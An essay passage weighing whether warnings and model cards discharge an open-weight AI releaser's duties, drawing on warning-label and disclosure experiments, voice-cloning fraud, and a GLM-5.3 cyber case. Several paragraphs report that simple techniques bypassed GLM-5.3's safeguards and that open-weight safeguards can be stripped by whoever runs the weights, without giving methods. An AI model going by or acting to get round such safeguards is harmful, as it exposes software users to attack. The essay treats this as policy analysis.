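In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) propose RiskCards, each of which describes one risk of language models, including whom it could harm and what has to happen for the harm to occur. But they warn that people can treat any documentation standard as a box-ticking exercise that "counter-intuitively absolves responsibility for those who build and distribute models". They insist that listing risks should not replace efforts to reduce them.

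Their own paper disclaims liability for any misuse of its examples. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because they acknowledge that malicious users could learn from the examples and explain that they limited the danger by printing only illustrative prompts and not revealing which model produced which output.

Derczynski and colleagues warn that documentation may have this effect, but they offer no evidence that it does. The closest experimental test, *Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation* (Laughery, Laughery and colleagues, 1998), concerns consumer products. In four experiments, psychology students at two Texas universities read about accidents and divided 100% of the responsibility among the manufacturer, the retailer and the consumer. Retailers usually received 7% or less.

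| Experiment | Students | Warning on the product | Consumer's share | Manufacturer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | Yes | 94% | 4% |
| 1 | | No | 68% | 31% |
| 2 | 71 | Good | 79% | 15% |
| 2 | | Poor | 76% | 20% |
| 2 | | None | 41% | 50% |
| 3 | 38 | Good | 83% | 11% |
| 3 | | Poor | 69% | 25% |
| 4 | 88 | Yes | 85% | 11% |
| 4 | | No | 41% | 49% |

In the first experiment, each student read eight scenarios, either all with warnings or all without. Warnings had a large effect for products with hidden chemical hazards. The consumer's share rose from 43% to 92% for fertiliser, but only from 93% to 98% for an axe, whose danger is obvious.

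In one scenario, as in the pensioner's case, the victim never saw the label. A woman in late pregnancy takes ibuprofen for toothache, and her baby is born with severe brain damage. When the label warned against using the drug in the last three months of pregnancy, the mother's share rose from 51% to 91% and the manufacturer's fell from 46% to 3%.

The second experiment used eight other products, including a trampoline, a carpet cleaner and an infant's cradle, and compared good and poor warnings with none. Good warnings had pictures and colour and spelled out the hazard and its consequences, while poor ones were vague paragraphs. Across the first two experiments, consumers received 76% to 94% of the responsibility with a warning and 41% to 68% without one, but the effects of good and poor warnings were statistically indistinguishable. If people judge model cards in the same way, a stock phrase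 about "potential misuse" could shift as much blame to users as a candid disclosure.

Laughery and colleagues suspected that the students had noticed only that a warning was present, because none of them had seen both a good and a poor one. In the third experiment, each student compared good and poor warnings for the same eight products. Quality now mattered, and the manufacturer's share of responsibility was 25% with a poor warning and 11% with a good one. The researchers concede that some students may have guessed the experiment's purpose and answered accordingly.

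The fourth experiment used ten products and also varied how badly the victim was hurt. Severity made little difference overall. Students assigned the manufacturer 32% of the responsibility for severe injuries and 28% for mild ones. When there was a warning, however, they held the manufacturer more responsible for severe injuries than for mild ones with nearly every product. Laughery and colleagues suggest that people may expect manufacturers of very dangerous products to consider safer designs as well as provide warnings.

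### Recent experiments with AI

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI. In one case, a fan clones an influencer's voice and posts the recordings on a forum. A scammer uses a recording to convince the influencer's husband that she has been kidnapped, and he pays $100,000. The participants divided fault among the victims, the fan, the company behind the AI tool and the AI system itself. They then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot bear legal fault.

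About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one of their two cases. When the AI was then excluded, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company in 73% of the case judgements that had blamed it. This is partly because everyone's share grew, but 27% showed a shift even after allowing for that. In a case about a leaked novel, one participant raised the novelist's share from 10% to 25% and cut the company's from 40% to 30%. Observers may therefore shift blame from the technology to people like the pensioner.

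The experiment can't show what effect a caveat has. In another of its cases, the AI system tells people with kidney conditions to see a doctor before following its diet plan, but everyone who judged that case saw the same warning. Each case also involved a company that had both developed and deployed its system. Nguyen and colleagues regard the division of liability between separate developers and deployers as mainly a matter for their contracts, but an open-weight releaser usually hasn't negotiated a contract with anyone.

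*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that people still held developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as a main cause of the harm. They judged a developer who ignored safety evaluations for profit much like one who never ran any, but the AI's autonomy also differed between the two cases, which confounds the comparison.

Other researchers have varied AI warnings without measuring blame. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people were recruited to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a label warning of this, and some also read about the harm it can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that some users take a disclaimer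 as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. If observers blame users more after such a warning, they may be blaming people it did little to protect.

### Perceived and actual responsibility

The students' judgements are some evidence about responsibility, since warning people of a hidden danger fulfils a duty and failing to follow a warning can be careless. But the judgements can't show that the manufacturers' actual responsibility fell by as much as the percentages did.

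The second and third experiments are hard to reconcile if the answers simply track responsibility. Students treated vague and explicit warnings alike until they saw them side by side, but a manufacturer's responsibility can't depend on whether an observer has a second label for comparison. Laughery and colleagues also mention two biases that may have inflated the consumers' shares of responsibility. Hindsight makes a danger look more obvious than it was, and people like to think they would have been more careful than the victim.

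The method also builds in the pie fallacy. Because the shares had to add up to 100%, a student who thought a warning made the consumer more careless could give the consumer a larger share only by giving somebody else a smaller one, even if she thought the manufacturer's conduct was no better. And the ibuprofen story leaves out whether the manufacturer could have made the drug safer, so students could hardly judge whether it should have.

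A defender of the manufacturer could reply that warning the mother was the best available way to protect the baby, and that she had strong reason to heed the warning. That may justify much of the shift in responsibility. The same defense would not work for the speech company, because it could have changed its model, and the strangers it warned had much less reason to care about the pensioner.

Defamation law shows how a warning can add to one party's responsibility without reducing another's. According to *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), an effective disclaimer on a chatbot may make a user more liable for repeating a false statement about someone, because the user knew it might be inaccurate. The disclaimer affects liability for the chatbot's own statement only if it leads the user to understand that the output is untrue. A user who dismisses the disclaimer as boilerplate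 and believes the statement could therefore be liable for repeating it, while the disclaimer does not reduce the company's liability.

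## Whether disclosing a risk makes people readier to take it

If observers blame a company less once it has published a warning, the company may publish a model it would otherwise have fixed or held back. One possible reason is *moral licensing*, in which people feel freer to act badly after doing something that seems good. An engineer at the speech company might stop worrying about the weak watermark once she has written it up, because "we warned them". Another possible reason is that people expect the warning to protect them from criticism. Her manager may still be uneasy about the watermark but think the model card will be a good answer if a newspaper calls. If everyone made it clear that a model card excuses nothing, the manager would lose this protection, but the engineer might feel just as relieved.

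Disclosure could also make the company more careful. If it has to publish that testers removed the watermark in half of their attempts, it may strengthen the watermark first.

The best-known experiments on these effects concern advisers with a conflict of interest, which is a personal stake in giving bad advice.

### Coin jars and house prices

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes their experiment with 147 students in detail. Some students, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator.

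Estimators earned up to $5 for accurately guessing how much money was in a jar. The jars held $18.16 on average. Some advisers were paid on the same terms. The rest had a conflict of interest, because they earned up to $5.50 if the estimator guessed too high. About half of the conflicted advisers knew that the estimator would learn how they were paid from a note under their suggestion.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
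|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator would learn of the conflict. The evidence that this hurt the estimators is weaker. Their earnings fell by 34 cents, just short of statistical significance, and their average guess was almost exactly right. The accuracy of that average was partly luck, since students tended to undervalue the jars and the exaggerated advice offset that error. Individual guesses still missed by more, $6.69 on average compared with $5.14 without disclosure.

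A second experiment in the dissertation avoided this problem by using four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for all four houses, and advisers had extra information such as the prices of comparable homes. Conflicted advisers suggested prices $31,351 above their own estimates when they did not disclose the conflict and $51,562 above when they did. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough. They earned 87 cents per house, while those who did not know earned $1.37, and the difference was significant.

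The advisers may have exaggerated because the disclosure eased their consciences, an effect called moral licensing. They may also have done so to make up for the distrust they expected. Releasers have no obvious equivalent of this second motive, since making a model more dangerous does not offset a warning about it. The results therefore apply to releasers only to the extent that moral licensing, or expected protection, explains them.

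*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested the two explanations separately. According to the summary in *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, while a smaller group held back because they expected estimators to discount obvious exaggeration. In another study, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if a disclosure came first. Loewenstein and colleagues take this as strong evidence of moral licensing, but it is equally consistent with advisers expecting disclosure to protect them, because an adviser who knows that people judge this way can count on their leniency.

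### When advisers could refuse the conflict

The advisers in those experiments could not avoid having a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have one. They first repeated the earlier result with 97 pairs of people and a grid of 900 dots, 409 of them filled in. The adviser knew how many were filled, while the other person saw only nine dots. Advisers with an unavoidable conflict overstated the number by an average of 29 when the conflict was not disclosed and 92 when it was.

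In the next experiment, 101 advisers chose how to earn their money. They could receive $5 if the other person's guess was within ten dots of the truth, or $10 if it was at least 100 too high. When nobody would find out, 63% chose the $10 option, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they would have to disclose their choice, only 33% did. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8. The share of guessers who were correct rose from 14% to 35%, and guessers' average earnings rose from $0.71 to $1.73.

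A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, had a similar result. Of those who did not have to disclose, 39% accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% of those who had to. Of the 85 advisers who could choose whether to disclose, 20 accepted the conflict, and all 65 who refused it told the person they were advising that they had refused.

Most of the advisers who refused the conflict of interest gave ethical reasons. People like to describe themselves as ethical, but refusing did cost advisers money in the second experiment, where those who refused earned $1.79 on average and those who accepted earned $3.33.

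Advisers who accepted the conflict gave no better advice when they had to disclose it. In the third experiment, they overstated the number of dots by 146 with disclosure and by 144 without it. Disclosure helped because fewer advisers accepted a conflict. If releasers behave similarly, requiring them to publish the watermark results might protect the pensioner by leading some companies to fix or withhold their models, but it would do little to make the remaining releases safer.

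Sah and Loewenstein also mention cases outside the laboratory. Restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner when they had to display hygiene grades, and car manufacturers improved their designs after ratings of how easily cars roll over were published. These cases are closer to a model release than the experiment with dots is, because the businesses changed a product before customers used it.

### Reputation and plausible deniability

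Advisers in real life usually have a reputation to protect, which might keep them honest after a disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) tested this with 72 participants. Those playing investors chose between two jars of coins based on an adviser's estimates, received the value of the jar they chose, and rated the adviser from one to five stars. Advisers earned 75 cents each time an investor picked them, plus 50 cents if the investor chose a particular jar. A one-star advantage over a rival raised an adviser's chance of being picked by about 32 percentage points.

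Advisers valued a jar about 52 cents higher if it was the bonus jar, but only when investors knew about the bonus. The effect is small for jars worth about $18, and the evidence for it is modest. A simple comparison gives a 1% probability of seeing so large a difference by chance, but this rises to about 10% after correcting for the many estimates each adviser made. Investors did not rate advisers significantly lower after disclosure, so the advisers who slanted their estimates seem to have suffered little for it.

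Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review experiments where this happened when recipients received feedback and advisers could build reputations, when recipients could punish bad advice, or when the advisers' profession expected them to put clients first. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. In one, advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, and recipients could often see afterwards that the advice was outside it. A doctor who recommends a sponsor's drug, by contrast, can usually claim, and may sincerely believe, that it was the best choice.

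Cain helped run the original experiments and so has a stake in defending them. But Deck and Tracy give the objection some independent support, since the investors in their study could rate advisers but could not easily tell whether an estimate was dishonest.

A releaser's decision is usually easy to defend, because reasonable people can disagree about whether, for example, a watermark that fails half the time is good enough. A specific disclosure makes the facts behind the decision easier to check, since anyone with the weights can repeat the watermark test. A company that writes only "this model may be misused" faces much less scrutiny, so it has less reason to improve the model before releasing it.

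Cain and Banker also warn that people may rely on disclosure instead of reducing the conflict, a simpler danger that they think may matter most. The speech company's staff could make the same mistake by polishing the model card instead of fixing the watermark, even if nobody felt licensed or protected.

### Doubts about moral licensing

Moral licensing is less well established than it once seemed. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of published experiments with two and a half times as many participants. About 73% of the original findings showed licensing. Of the 25 repeated findings, 8% showed licensing, 72% showed no effect, and 20% showed the opposite, with good behaviour leading to more good behaviour. Don Moore, who worked on the coin-jar experiment, was one of the researchers.

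The repeated studies all took place online, which may matter. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found moderate evidence that licensing occurs when other people are watching, and moderate evidence that it does not occur when nobody is. Releasing a model is a public act, so the results for observed behaviour are more relevant. But if people relax their standards mainly because others have seen them behave well, licensing looks much like expecting to be protected from criticism.

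These doubts do not undermine the finding that conflicted advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. They make it less certain why.

### From advisers to releasers

Like the advisers, a releaser knows more than the people it warns and may gain from exposing others to a loss. It also knows when it decides to release that a warning will accompany the model, at least if it has already planned the model card. But the advisers warned the person they might harm, whereas the speech company warns the firm and the pensioner loses the money. If the engineer thought carefully about "we warned them", she would notice that they hadn't warned the pensioner, so the thought should ease her conscience less.

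The company can also avoid the danger, by strengthening the watermark or keeping the weights private, as the advisers in *Nothing to Declare* could avoid their conflict. This is a reason to expect the company to be more careful if it has to publish the test results. But those advisers gave up only a few dollars by avoiding the conflict. The company can't remove the danger completely without weakening the voice copying that customers want, and a competitor may publish a similar model anyway. Managers who believe they have no choice but to release may behave more like advisers who could not avoid their conflict.

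Sah and Loewenstein suggest that disclosure is a stronger deterrent when the temptation is greater. A doctor who accepts a holiday gains more than one who accepts free pens, but also has more to disclose. Similarly, a company should find it more embarrassing to publish a grave danger than a slight one, but only if readers can tell the difference, which is another reason to report measurements.

The experiments tested individuals, but teams usually make release decisions. In the coin-jar study, about 70% of the advisers who disclosed a conflict exaggerated more than the average adviser who did not. Cain points out that majority voting could strengthen such a tendency, since a ten-person team would exaggerate if six members favoured it but not if only four did. He also expects "we followed the rules and warned the audience" to be a persuasive argument within a group, although he accepts that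 a determined minority can change the majority's mind. This is speculation from research on other group decisions, but it suggests that a releaser should give its safety staff enough authority to delay a launch.

### Evidence from actual releases

None of these experiments involved a decision to publish a model. Actual releases are more direct evidence, but the cases described above have several possible explanations. Microsoft had published a warning about VibeVoice but still took the code down, so companies that publish warnings do not always stop caring what happens next. OpenAI changed its attacker simulation for gpt-oss after outside criticism, which suggests that scrutiny improved the testing, but it also released the models while disclosing that it had not followed some urgent advice. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the danger itself, which does not show that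 having to write about the danger made any difference.

Stability AI and the leaders of the deepfake project relied on disclaimers and licences to protect themselves. Neither defence depended on telling anyone much about the danger, so these cases are not good evidence that candid disclosure encourages risk-taking.

Simply comparing well-documented releases with poorly documented ones could be misleading. Careful developers probably write better model cards and also take fewer risks, so good documentation could go with safer releases even if writing it made every developer slightly bolder. A developer that drops a model after writing up its dangers may never publish the write-up, so the comparison would miss the cases where disclosure worked best. A fairer test would give many development teams the same imaginary model and test results, tell a random half that their risk assessment would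 be public, and compare how many in each group chose to release, delay or change the model.

### The incentive against candour

Releasers may also disclose less if they expect to lose trust by disclosing. In a role-playing study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people heard a recorded doctor recommend a treatment. Those who also heard him disclose that he would profit from it trusted him less and were less willing to consult him again, although his advice was identical. That distrust may be sensible, but it gives a doctor who notices it a reason not to disclose. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, note that researchers have paid less attention to how disclosure affects the relationship with an adviser than to its other effects.

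Withholding information is less attractive when people notice it. In the third experiment with dots, some advisers could choose whether to disclose, and the people they advised learned if an adviser had declined. Advisers who declined received an average trust rating of 2.56 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for advisers who disclosed, though most of those who disclosed had no conflict to report. Outside the laboratory, people often don't notice that information is missing. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films withheld from critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some filmgoers don't infer that a film without reviews is probably poor. A hosting site could make missing disclosures more noticeable by displaying "no misuse tests reported" beside the download button.

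The releaser can also avoid having anything to disclose by not testing. Suppose, with invented figures, that after a fraud the speech company would lose $1 million through criticism if it had published the watermark's weakness, but only $400,000 if it had never tested the watermark. If it had tested and kept quiet, outsiders would usually assume it had not tested, and it would also lose $400,000. But there is a 10% chance that the truth would leak, in which case it would lose $3 million. Its expected loss from keeping quiet is 10% of $3 million plus 90% of $400,000, or $660,000.

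| What the company does | Expected loss | Expected loss if an untested release costs $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and publishes the result | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Tests and keeps quiet | $660,000 | $1,380,000 |
| Does not test | $400,000 | $1,200,000 |

With the original figures, a company fares worst if it discloses the risks it finds and best if it never tests. If critics judge untested releases more harshly, it fares best by disclosing. Hiding results also becomes a worse option, even though the penalty for a leak is unchanged, because a company that hides its results usually looks like one that never tested.

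A defender of the argument for discharge might instead propose promising candid releasers that nobody will blame them. More companies would probably then publish what they know. But in *Nothing to Declare*, having to disclose a conflict of interest deterred advisers from accepting one because they did not want to look biased or lose the other person's trust. If a warning cleared the speech company of all blame, the prospect of publishing its test results would give it much less reason to fix the watermark. Critics can give the company credit for revealing the weakness while still asking whether it should have released the model.

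Fear of criticism may explain why a company hides a known danger, but it doesn't justify hiding it. Cicero's house seller also had a reason to keep quiet. Concealing the watermark results from the firm is wrong even if releasing the model was justified. If critics do treat candid companies worse than secretive ones, the company can fairly complain, but it still isn't entitled to leave the firm and the pensioner exposed.

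## When a warning is enough and what else may be owed

A company that publishes its watermark results has told deployers what they need to know. It may owe more, depending partly on what else it could have done about the weak watermark. Safety engineers have long ranked such options.

### Design, guard, warn

Safety engineers first try to remove a hazard from the design. If they can't, they guard people against it, and they rely on warnings only for the danger that remains. A company that makes drain opener might look for a less caustic formula. If nothing milder clears drains, it can fit a cap that small children can't open and tell users on the label to wear rubber gloves.

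This order reflects how the measures fail. A milder formula protects everyone, including people who never think about it, while a cap stops protecting a child as soon as an adult leaves it off. A label works only if the user reads it, understands it and wears the gloves every time. Viscusi (1996), in *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, cites research from the early 1980s in which only 40% of consumers recalled reading the ingredients on food packaging. He adds that American law can penalise a company for warning too little but not for warning too much, which gives companies a reason to add excessive warnings that may weaken the important ones.

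Product law contains a similar principle, both in the European Union's product liability directive and in the United States. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law holds that a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a danger generally may not leave much of it in place and warn about it instead. A knife maker can leave the blade sharp because a blunt kitchen knife, though safer, would be useless and so not a reasonable design. For the same reason, the speech company doesn't have to weaken its model so much that people who have lost their voices can no longer use it.

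Warnings could not make three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles safe enough. They could tip over in a turn unless the rider shifted his body correctly. The owner's manual discussed this, but Viscusi notes that first-time riders might still not know it. Manufacturers stopped selling new ones in the late 1980s under a settlement with the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. Viscusi regards this as an implicit recognition that banning sales was better than changing the warning again. Manufacturers could still sell four-wheeled models, which were safer.

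The three-wheeler riders were the people most at risk, they could read the manual, and they had every reason not to crash. If a warning wasn't enough for them, it is a much weaker substitute for safer design when the person at risk is a pensioner who has never heard of the product. The settlement also left existing three-wheelers with their owners. Those vehicles eventually wore out, but model weights don't, and anyone can copy them.

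### Telling people to stay away from the danger

In *No Mud Pies* (2007), the legal scholar Catherine O'Neill criticises a similar reliance on warnings in environmental policy. She describes a lakeside recreation site in Idaho where mining and smelting had contaminated the soil with lead. Officials paved the car park and spread clean topsoil over one area, but left the rest as it was. They put up a large sign telling visitors to wash their hands and toys, avoid picnicking on the ground, and keep children out of the mud.

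She calls this approach *risk avoidance*, because it makes the people exposed to a danger responsible for avoiding it. Under *risk reduction*, whoever produces the danger has to prevent it or clean it up. She argues that governments have drifted from reduction to avoidance without openly deciding to. In 2005, for example, observers expected US regulators to make coal-fired power stations cut their mercury emissions by 90% within three years. The regulators instead required a 50% cut by 2020 at the earliest, and kept advising people to limit the fish they ate. Such advice already covered 35% of the country's lake area in 2004. Agencies described it as temporary, but some of it dated from the 1970s.

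Following the advice also has drawbacks. People who stop eating local fish lose a healthy food and sometimes a way of life, and O'Neill points out that this burden falls disproportionately on Native American tribes and the poor. Likewise, telling pensioners to distrust familiar voices on the telephone may save someone's money, but it also leads grandmothers to hang up on their real grandsons, and the company that released the speech model bears none of that burden.

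The argument for warning people away from a polluted lake instead of cleaning it up is that a sign is cheap, while a cleanup can cost millions that would sometimes do more good elsewhere. Nobody can collect every copy of an open-weight model after its release, so advice to the public may be the best protection left. That is a good reason to give the advice, but it does not justify the decision to release the model, which left no better option.

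Viscusi is more positive about warnings than O'Neill is. He disagrees with the legal scholar Howard Latin, who thinks people handle warnings so badly that the law should put responsibility for safety on manufacturers. Viscusi replies that a manufacturer can't watch whether a customer wears gloves, and that a warning lets careful people protect themselves while others knowingly take a risk. A releaser likewise can't supervise deployers. But Viscusi also holds that information generally has no value to people unless it changes what they do.

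### Duties besides disclosure

A company that has tested nothing has little to disclose. A duty to disclose known risks therefore achieves little without a duty to investigate the risks that a careful developer could discover. How much investigation is reasonable depends on how powerful the model is and what the developer can afford. It would be unreasonable to expect a student to match the testing Thinking Machines Lab did for its Inkling models, which covered harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them in 17 languages, using text, images and audio.

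With open weights, the tests should also cover the model without its safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 was potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. A releaser who published only the first finding would leave out the fact that attackers can remove the protection.

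The releaser may also have to *reduce* the risk. The most durable way is to keep a dangerous ability out of the model, for example by filtering the training data, because this removes the hazard rather than guarding against it. Thinking Machines Lab is studying this approach for abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, but says it is not yet an established solution. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, a recent preprint found that no current method withstands every attempt to tamper with an open model. The problem is worse for voice cloning because the dangerous ability is also the useful one.

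Another duty is to *choose the form of release* carefully. A company can offer a model through its own servers, give the weights to vetted recipients, or let anyone download them. Only the last is irreversible. The duties to *respond* to harm and help *repair* it apply mainly after release.

| Duty | Before publishing the weights | After publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Test the model with and without its safeguards | Test a retained copy against new attacks and study reports of misuse |
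| Reduce | Weaken dangerous abilities and add safeguards | Offer a safer version, without being able to change existing copies |
| Choose the form of release | Decide who receives the weights and when | Apply the lessons to the next model |
| Respond | Set up a way for anyone to report harm | Correct the documentation, warn those who can act, and help them detect the model's output |
| Repair | Set money aside or buy insurance | Apologise, compensate victims, or pay into a fund for them |

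Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so it would be unfair to blame the speech company for failing to recall its weights. But because the company chose to release weights it couldn't recall, it has to do more beforehand than the operator of a hosted model, who can fix mistakes later.

The duties to respond and repair remain, but they are weaker. The company can give banks a tool that detects its model's voices even if it can't stop anyone from using them. Its duty to repair is clearest when it released the model carelessly and someone can trace the harm to the model. If the release was justified, the case for payment depends on whether fairness requires those who benefit from open models to share the victims' losses. A company with large revenues can contribute to a fund, but an unpaid volunteer may be able to offer only an apology and a correction.

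### Four factors and four releases

Whether a warning is enough depends on who bears the risk, how severe it is, whether the recipients can manage it, and what safer options the releaser had. The following cases differ on all four.

| Release | Who bears the risk | Severity | Can recipients manage it? | Safer option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's small model for writing game dialogue | Mainly its users | Slight | Yes, by reading the output | None worth the effort |
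| A research model that makes factual errors | Deployers and people who rely on their products | Slight to serious, depending on the use | Largely, by checking the answers | Show the source of each answer |
| The voice-cloning model | Strangers | Loss of life savings | Honest deployers can in part, but fraudsters don't want to | Licensed voices, hosted access, or release to clinics first |
| A model that gives serious help with cyberattacks | Anyone who relies on vulnerable software | Potentially very great, with many victims at once | Software makers can in part, but ordinary users hardly can | Give defenders access first |

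The hobbyist has fine-tuned a small model to write lines for fantasy characters, and he knows that it sometimes produces obscenities. One sentence saying so on the model's page is enough of a warning. He should also try the model out for an evening before publishing it and correct the page if somebody reports a worse problem, but it would be unreasonable to expect him to arrange outside testing or set up a compensation fund.

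He is in this position because of what his model does, not because he is an amateur. People working at home with a few photographs and a gaming computer also make some of the add-ons that copy real women's likenesses. The woman depicted bears the risk and can do almost nothing to manage it, and the safer option is not to make the add-on. A warning against misuse does not discharge its creator's duties to her.

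The research model comes from a university laboratory and summarises medical papers. Suppose 8 of every 100 summaries contain a mistake. Hardly anyone wants a wrong summary, so a warning can work here much as it does on drain opener. Viscusi distinguishes two purposes of warnings, and the laboratory's model card should serve both. "Do not use this model to choose treatments" helps people decide whether to use it, and "check every dose against the original paper" helps them use it safely.

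But a deployer may build the model into an app for nurses who never see the card. If the laboratory can easily make the model quote the passage behind each claim, it should, because the nurses will then see the quotation even without the warning. And if it learns a month later that most of the mistakes concern children's doses, it should revise the card and alert the deployers it knows about. With those precautions, disclosure meets most of the laboratory's obligation.

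For the voice-cloning model, a warning is necessary but not enough, because the people who cause most of the harm don't want to manage the risk. There are also safer ways to help people who have lost their voices, such as giving the weights to speech clinics first. A company that published the weights to everyone without seriously considering these options has failed in a duty, even if its model card disclosed every known risk.

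That judgement would change if the company could show that equally good voice-cloning models were already free and easy to use. It might then owe little more than candid disclosure and reasonable testing before release, though it should still respond when it learns of fraud.

How much each of the four factors matters depends on the others. A warning may be enough even for a severe danger if the only people at risk are well-informed adults who choose to face it. A warning is clearly inadequate when the danger is severe, the people exposed can't manage it, and the releaser had a reasonable safer option. If no safer form of release exists, the releaser has to decide whether the benefits justify releasing the model at all.

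### GLM-5.3 and the cyberattack case

Models that can seriously help with cyberattacks now exist. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the defenders it gave access to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

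Z.AI did more than publish a warning. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that it postponed the release of the weights for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen safeguards. It gave selected partners access first and planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told them he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

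Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in September, judged the safeguards inadequate. In their simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders.

Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this comparison. The comparison also matters less than it may seem, because attackers who have the weights can remove even excellent safeguards. Stronger safeguards would have delayed unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The more important choices were to train the model for this work and then let anyone download it.

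Independent evidence shows that software users bear the risk. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in the Firefox browser, it publishes the fix before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. With $1,000 of computing, it could build a web page that let an attacker read the files of anyone who opened it. Users could not protect themselves by updating because the update was not yet available.

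This finding also suggests that software makers most need to hear about the danger, because they can reduce it. Mozilla, for example, can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. A notice on GLM-5.3's download page reaches people who want the model, and software makers may not be among them. A releaser that knows about this danger should therefore tell software makers before it publishes the weights.

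The severity of the danger is still disputed. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would have been more or less fine, since little seemed to have changed a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and he doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period. Defenders using other models also find flaws, so the disclosures don't show that criminals used GLM-5.3. But turning a flaw into a successful crime takes several more steps, so a quiet first month doesn't establish that the model was safe.

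Results from Kimi K3, another open model, also suggested that the alarm was excessive. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July, US and UK government institutes found that Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of attack on none of 41 test tasks, while the best closed models without safeguards did so on an average of 20. But Lambert himself treats GLM-5.3, not Kimi K3, as the model that reached Mythos's level.

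### Staged release and the time it buys

Thinking Machines Lab gave the clearest account of how a releaser might decide such cases when it explained its policy on 31 July 2026. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the "ecosystem" is ready, meaning roughly whether society has the defences to cope with it. Because readiness can change, a model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe enough later. The company proposes to start with options such as monitored access through its own servers or access for vetted defenders, and to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage.

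On this approach, informing the people who download a model is not enough, because the releaser also has to consider whether everyone else could withstand its misuse. The company also accepts that showing a model is no more dangerous than existing ones is "important but not sufficient", because a model that is easier to customise or use could still make harm more likely. Its releases have not tested the policy much, since neither Inkling model was among the most capable and the company based its release decisions mainly on marginal risk.

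How much a staged release helps depends on how long the stages last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software and that defenders with early access fix 50 a week. A two-week head start leaves 900 flaws for attackers, while a 20-week head start leaves none. But if attackers can already obtain an equally capable model, the delay protects nobody. The delay also keeps the model from defenders the company did not select.

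Defenders have had a head start because closed models gained hacking abilities before open ones did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.AI could fairly say that defenders had been preparing since April, not just for two weeks. But it did not create that head start, and the next releaser will have less time to rely on if the gap keeps narrowing.

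### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

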